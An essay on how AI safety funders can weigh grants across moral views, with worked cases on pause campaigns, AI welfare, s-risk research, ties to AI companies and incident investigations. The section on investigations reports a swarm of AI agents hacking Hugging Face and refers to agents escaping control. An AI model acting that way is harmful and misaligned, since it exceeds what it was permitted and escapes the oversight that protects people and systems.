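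Preventing extinction also appeals to people who give no moral weight to future generations. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira, one of the recommenders for Tallinn's fund in 2026, says that AI extinction risk is Tallinn's top priority and quotes his reason that "literally everyone under the age of 60 is personally at risk".

The FAR.AI grant would therefore pass both forms of the unanimity screen if the funder expected the research to improve futures in which humanity survives. Otherwise, both forms might block it. The grant would be funded from a catastrophic-risk bucket in either case. A parliament with a large delegation focused on the long term would also fund it, unless the suffering-focused delegates offered something better in return for dropping the grant.

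### Campaigns to slow AI

The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (May 2026) records a $200,000 grant to a group that tries to build public support for the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe."

The moral objection comes from the view that only existing people count, since a long pause would cost some of them their lives. But PauseAI's message sets a condition for ending the pause, not a date. Suppose that the pause removes the whole risk of AI killing everyone. With Bostrom's death rates, the longest pause that leaves existing people no worse off depends on how large that risk was:

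| Risk of extinction without a pause | Longest pause that existing people should accept |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 2 years |
| 20% | about 9 years |
| 50% | about 29 years |

Two people who both give moral weight only to people alive today can disagree about a campaign for a ten-year pause in AI development because one puts the risk from AI at 5% and the other at 50%. That disagreement is factual, so it should not count in a moral screen. The funder has to settle on its own estimate of the risk before it can tell whether the campaign conflicts with the present-people view. If its estimate is 50%, that view gives it little reason to reject the campaign.

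Restrictions also differ in how much they would delay the benefits of AI. According to Shapira, Tallinn's list of "restrictive efforts" includes speed limits on training runs, liability laws, rules requiring companies to disclose when people are talking to a machine, and global off switches. Speed limits would delay the benefits by design. Disclosure rules would hardly delay them, and an off switch would do so only if somebody used it. A funder that excluded all advocacy would reject work on all four because of an objection that applies mainly to speed limits.

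If the funder expects a long pause and a modest reduction in risk, both screens block the PauseAI grant. A catastrophic-risk bucket could still fund it. In a bargain, the present-people representative might accept a campaign for a pause with a fixed end date, or allow a campaign for an open-ended pause in exchange for more spending on vaccines.

A recommender with her own share of the money can recommend a grant without anyone else's agreement. Nearly all of MIRI's 2025 recommendation came from the Freedom Track, which shows how much funding a few supporters can secure for an organisation. But the recommendation is weak evidence of a moral disagreement, because other recommenders may have doubted MIRI's tactics and two had a conflict of interest.

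### Research on the welfare of AI systems

In 2025, funders coordinated by Longview Philanthropy issued what *Digital minds in 2025* describes as the first large-scale funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness and moral status. A second call, Longview's *Request for Proposals*, offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million and fellowships for researchers worth $55,000 to $150,000 a year, and closed in July 2026. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* lists an earlier gift, a $6 million endowment announced in May 2024 for New York University's work on mind, ethics and policy.

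Longview Philanthropy's own call lists two common worries. People might wrongly treat AI systems as conscious and suffer economic or psychological harm as a result, and "overzealous sympathy" for AI models might block steps to reduce their risks. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a similar complaint in his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He called work on AI welfare premature and dangerous, partly because he thought it would feed people's delusions about chatbots.

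These objections rest mostly on factual assumptions, either that today's systems aren't conscious or that studying whether they are will make the public more gullible. Longview could reply that good research is needed to test these assumptions. Its call is for rigorous and open-minded work ahead of advocacy.

A moral objector could accept that an AI system suffers and still think its suffering doesn't matter. Someone who gives weight only to humans, like the Kantian in Rethink Priorities' software, would see no value in research on AI suffering, but usually no harm either. She would object if the research led to protections that harmed people. If a new rule stopped a company from shutting down or retraining a dangerous system, she would count the risk to humans but not the benefit to the system. Anyone screening grants for such objections would have to judge how likely such a rule was, which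 is another factual question.

Good Ventures, the largest donor in the field, declined to fund AI welfare research for a reason other than moral opposition to it. Moskovitz thought the areas he was declining were generally valuable. But he worried that work on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

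This fits awkwardly with what Berger told Smith. He thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but are unlikely to win a majority of votes or attract customers, even though "being weird is a cost". AI welfare is a very clear example. But funding a weird cause harms the donor's reputation and the rest of the donor's work, whichever worldview's budget the grant comes from, and a donor may decide that the harm is too great.

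AI welfare research fails the strict screen because it has no value under the human-only view. It passes the weak screen unless the funder expects costly protections to follow. A bucket helps only a subject that fits in it, and AI welfare falls between Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk worldview and its animal-inclusive one. Bargaining is more promising, because a study is cheap and its supporters care about it a lot. In the two-grant parliament, the suffering-focused delegates got such a study by giving up their vote on the other grant.

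### Research on preventing extreme suffering

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 in 2025 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent s-risks. Macroscopic Ventures, which gave about $30 million in 2025 according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, also supports the center. Macroscopic funds work to prevent conflict involving AI, to keep AI out of the hands of malevolent or fanatical people, and to improve AI welfare. The first two aims closely resemble the safeguards against cruelty and conflict that the two sides compromised on in the $100 million example.

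Hardly anyone seems to think research on preventing cruel outcomes from AI is wrong. The usual complaint, which Open Philanthropy shared, is that its target is narrower than preventing extinction. That may justify spending the money elsewhere, but it doesn't imply that the research makes the world worse. A long-term view would object to the research only if the two goals conflicted, for instance if an AI design made cruel outcomes less likely but extinction more likely.

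Of the $200,000, $117,000 came from the Mean Recommender and $83,000 from the Freedom Track, while the Main Track recommended nothing. This is surprising because the subject seems to need one strong supporter. A project can get most of its money from the Mean Recommender if many recommenders think fairly well of it but few think well enough of it to spend their own share. The published figures don't rule out the possibility that one or two very high ratings raised the average instead.

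The Center on Long-Term Risk also runs the *CLR Fund*, which supports other people's research on s-risks. The fund's managers make decisions by simple majority. Majority rule does less harm here than in a moral parliament, because the donors have already chosen the priority and the managers only have to judge the applicants.

S-risk research easily passes the weak screen. It may fail the strict one, since someone who counts only people alive now would see no value in it if the suffering lies centuries away. A suffering-focused bucket would fund it first, while a broad catastrophic-risk bucket might never fund it. In a bargain, a representative of the long-term view could easily agree to fund it, because it does no harm by her standards.

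### Working with AI companies

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). When UK AISI announced the first 60 awards, it also announced another £12 million in funding, which brought the total to £27 million. Other funders have a financial stake in AI companies. The EA Forum lists Anthropic's first two large funding rounds among Macroscopic's past investments. Shapira reports that Tallinn led the first of those rounds and is now one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

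Some critics think company money will bias the research or improve the reputation of dangerous products. They would change their minds if the evidence showed that cooperation made people safer. The moral objection is that a company has no right to expose the public to a risk of extinction without the public's consent, so others shouldn't help or profit.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The first condition concerns risk, but the second is at least partly about who has the right to decide, because the ban would stay in place without strong public support even if every scientist thought development was safe.

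Coefficient Giving's plan to donate shares in its AI investments to the Against Malaria Foundation addresses a worry about its motives, but not the objection that the companies shouldn't be building the technology. Berger also told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, but this doesn't address that objection either.

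If the objection covers money made from AI, it applies to most of the field. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says the next $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies going public. A funder that gave this view a veto would also have to turn down grants for bed nets, because the objection is to where the money came from, not what it buys.

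Bargaining also works poorly with such a view. A representative who thinks cooperating with the companies is merely bad can accept it in return for something else, but one who thinks it is forbidden may refuse any offer. The marketplace at least lets her keep her own share of the funding away from the companies, and a recommender who agrees with her can do the same.

### Investigating what went wrong

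In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped start and gave $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith. People of almost every moral view have a reason to want such an investigation, since they all need to know what the agents did, even if they have different fears about AI.

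Even the present-people view gives little reason to oppose this work. On Bostrom's numbers, an investigation that delayed the launch of a superintelligent AI by a month would be worth the delay if it cut the risk of extinction from 20% to about 19.8%. On a suffering-focused view, evidence about how agents escape control helps to prevent the worst outcomes as well as extinction. That view could count against the work only if the work's sole effect were to make survival more likely.

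The consent objection is harder to answer. OpenAI invited Redwood to investigate, and a clear account of the failure may help the company continue. But the company's opponents also benefit from an independent account of what its agents did, so someone can oppose the product without opposing the inquiry. Opponents have better grounds to object if the investigators keep their findings private or let the company edit them.

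The timing of the $36 million grant makes it harder to judge. Coefficient Giving made the grant eight months before the breach, so it funded an organisation, not this investigation. A moral screen in November 2025 would have had to judge research whose later uses nobody could foresee.

Evaluations of AI systems attract similarly wide support. All three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks and the Mean Recommender recommended money for METR, for a total of $548,000, though only $15,000 of that came from the Fairness Track.

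### Which work needs a funder with unusual views

The table shows the likely result for each kind of work if the funder considers the long-term, present-people, suffering-focused and human-only views. If the funder also considered the consent view, the results for all work involving an AI company would be in doubt.

| Work | Strict screen | Weak screen | Catastrophic-risk bucket | Bargain between views |
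|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Passes if it also improves surviving futures | Same | Funded | Funded |
| Open-ended pause campaign | Blocked if the pause would be long | Same | Possible | More likely with an end date |
| AI welfare research | Blocked | Passes unless it leads to costly protections | No clear place | Funded as part of a trade |
| S-risk research | Probably blocked | Passes | Low priority | Funded as a cheap concession |
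| Incident investigation | Passes | Passes | Funded | Funded |

A recommender with her own share could fund anything in the table. Pause campaigns, AI welfare and s-risk research depend most on such a recommender, or on a donor who already holds the relevant view. AI welfare and s-risk research can pass a weak screen, but that doesn't guarantee them funding. Their funding also depends on very few people. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* names three backers, one of which, the Navigation Fund, has since handed the work to the Astera Institute.

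Technical safety research would continue if any one of these donors stopped funding it, because governments, companies and several foundations all pay for it. Some organisations whose work most people approve of would not. Berger told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. Redwood needed a funder willing to spend $36 million on it, but not one with an unusual moral view.

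A small donor with a minority view can therefore make a large difference by acting on it. Another $200,000 would double the recorded grant to either PauseAI US or the Center on Long-Term Risk, but add less than 1% to the grants to FAR.AI and Redwood. Whether the money would do more good at the first two groups depends on how well each group could use it, and on whether the donor would still hold her view after hearing the objections.
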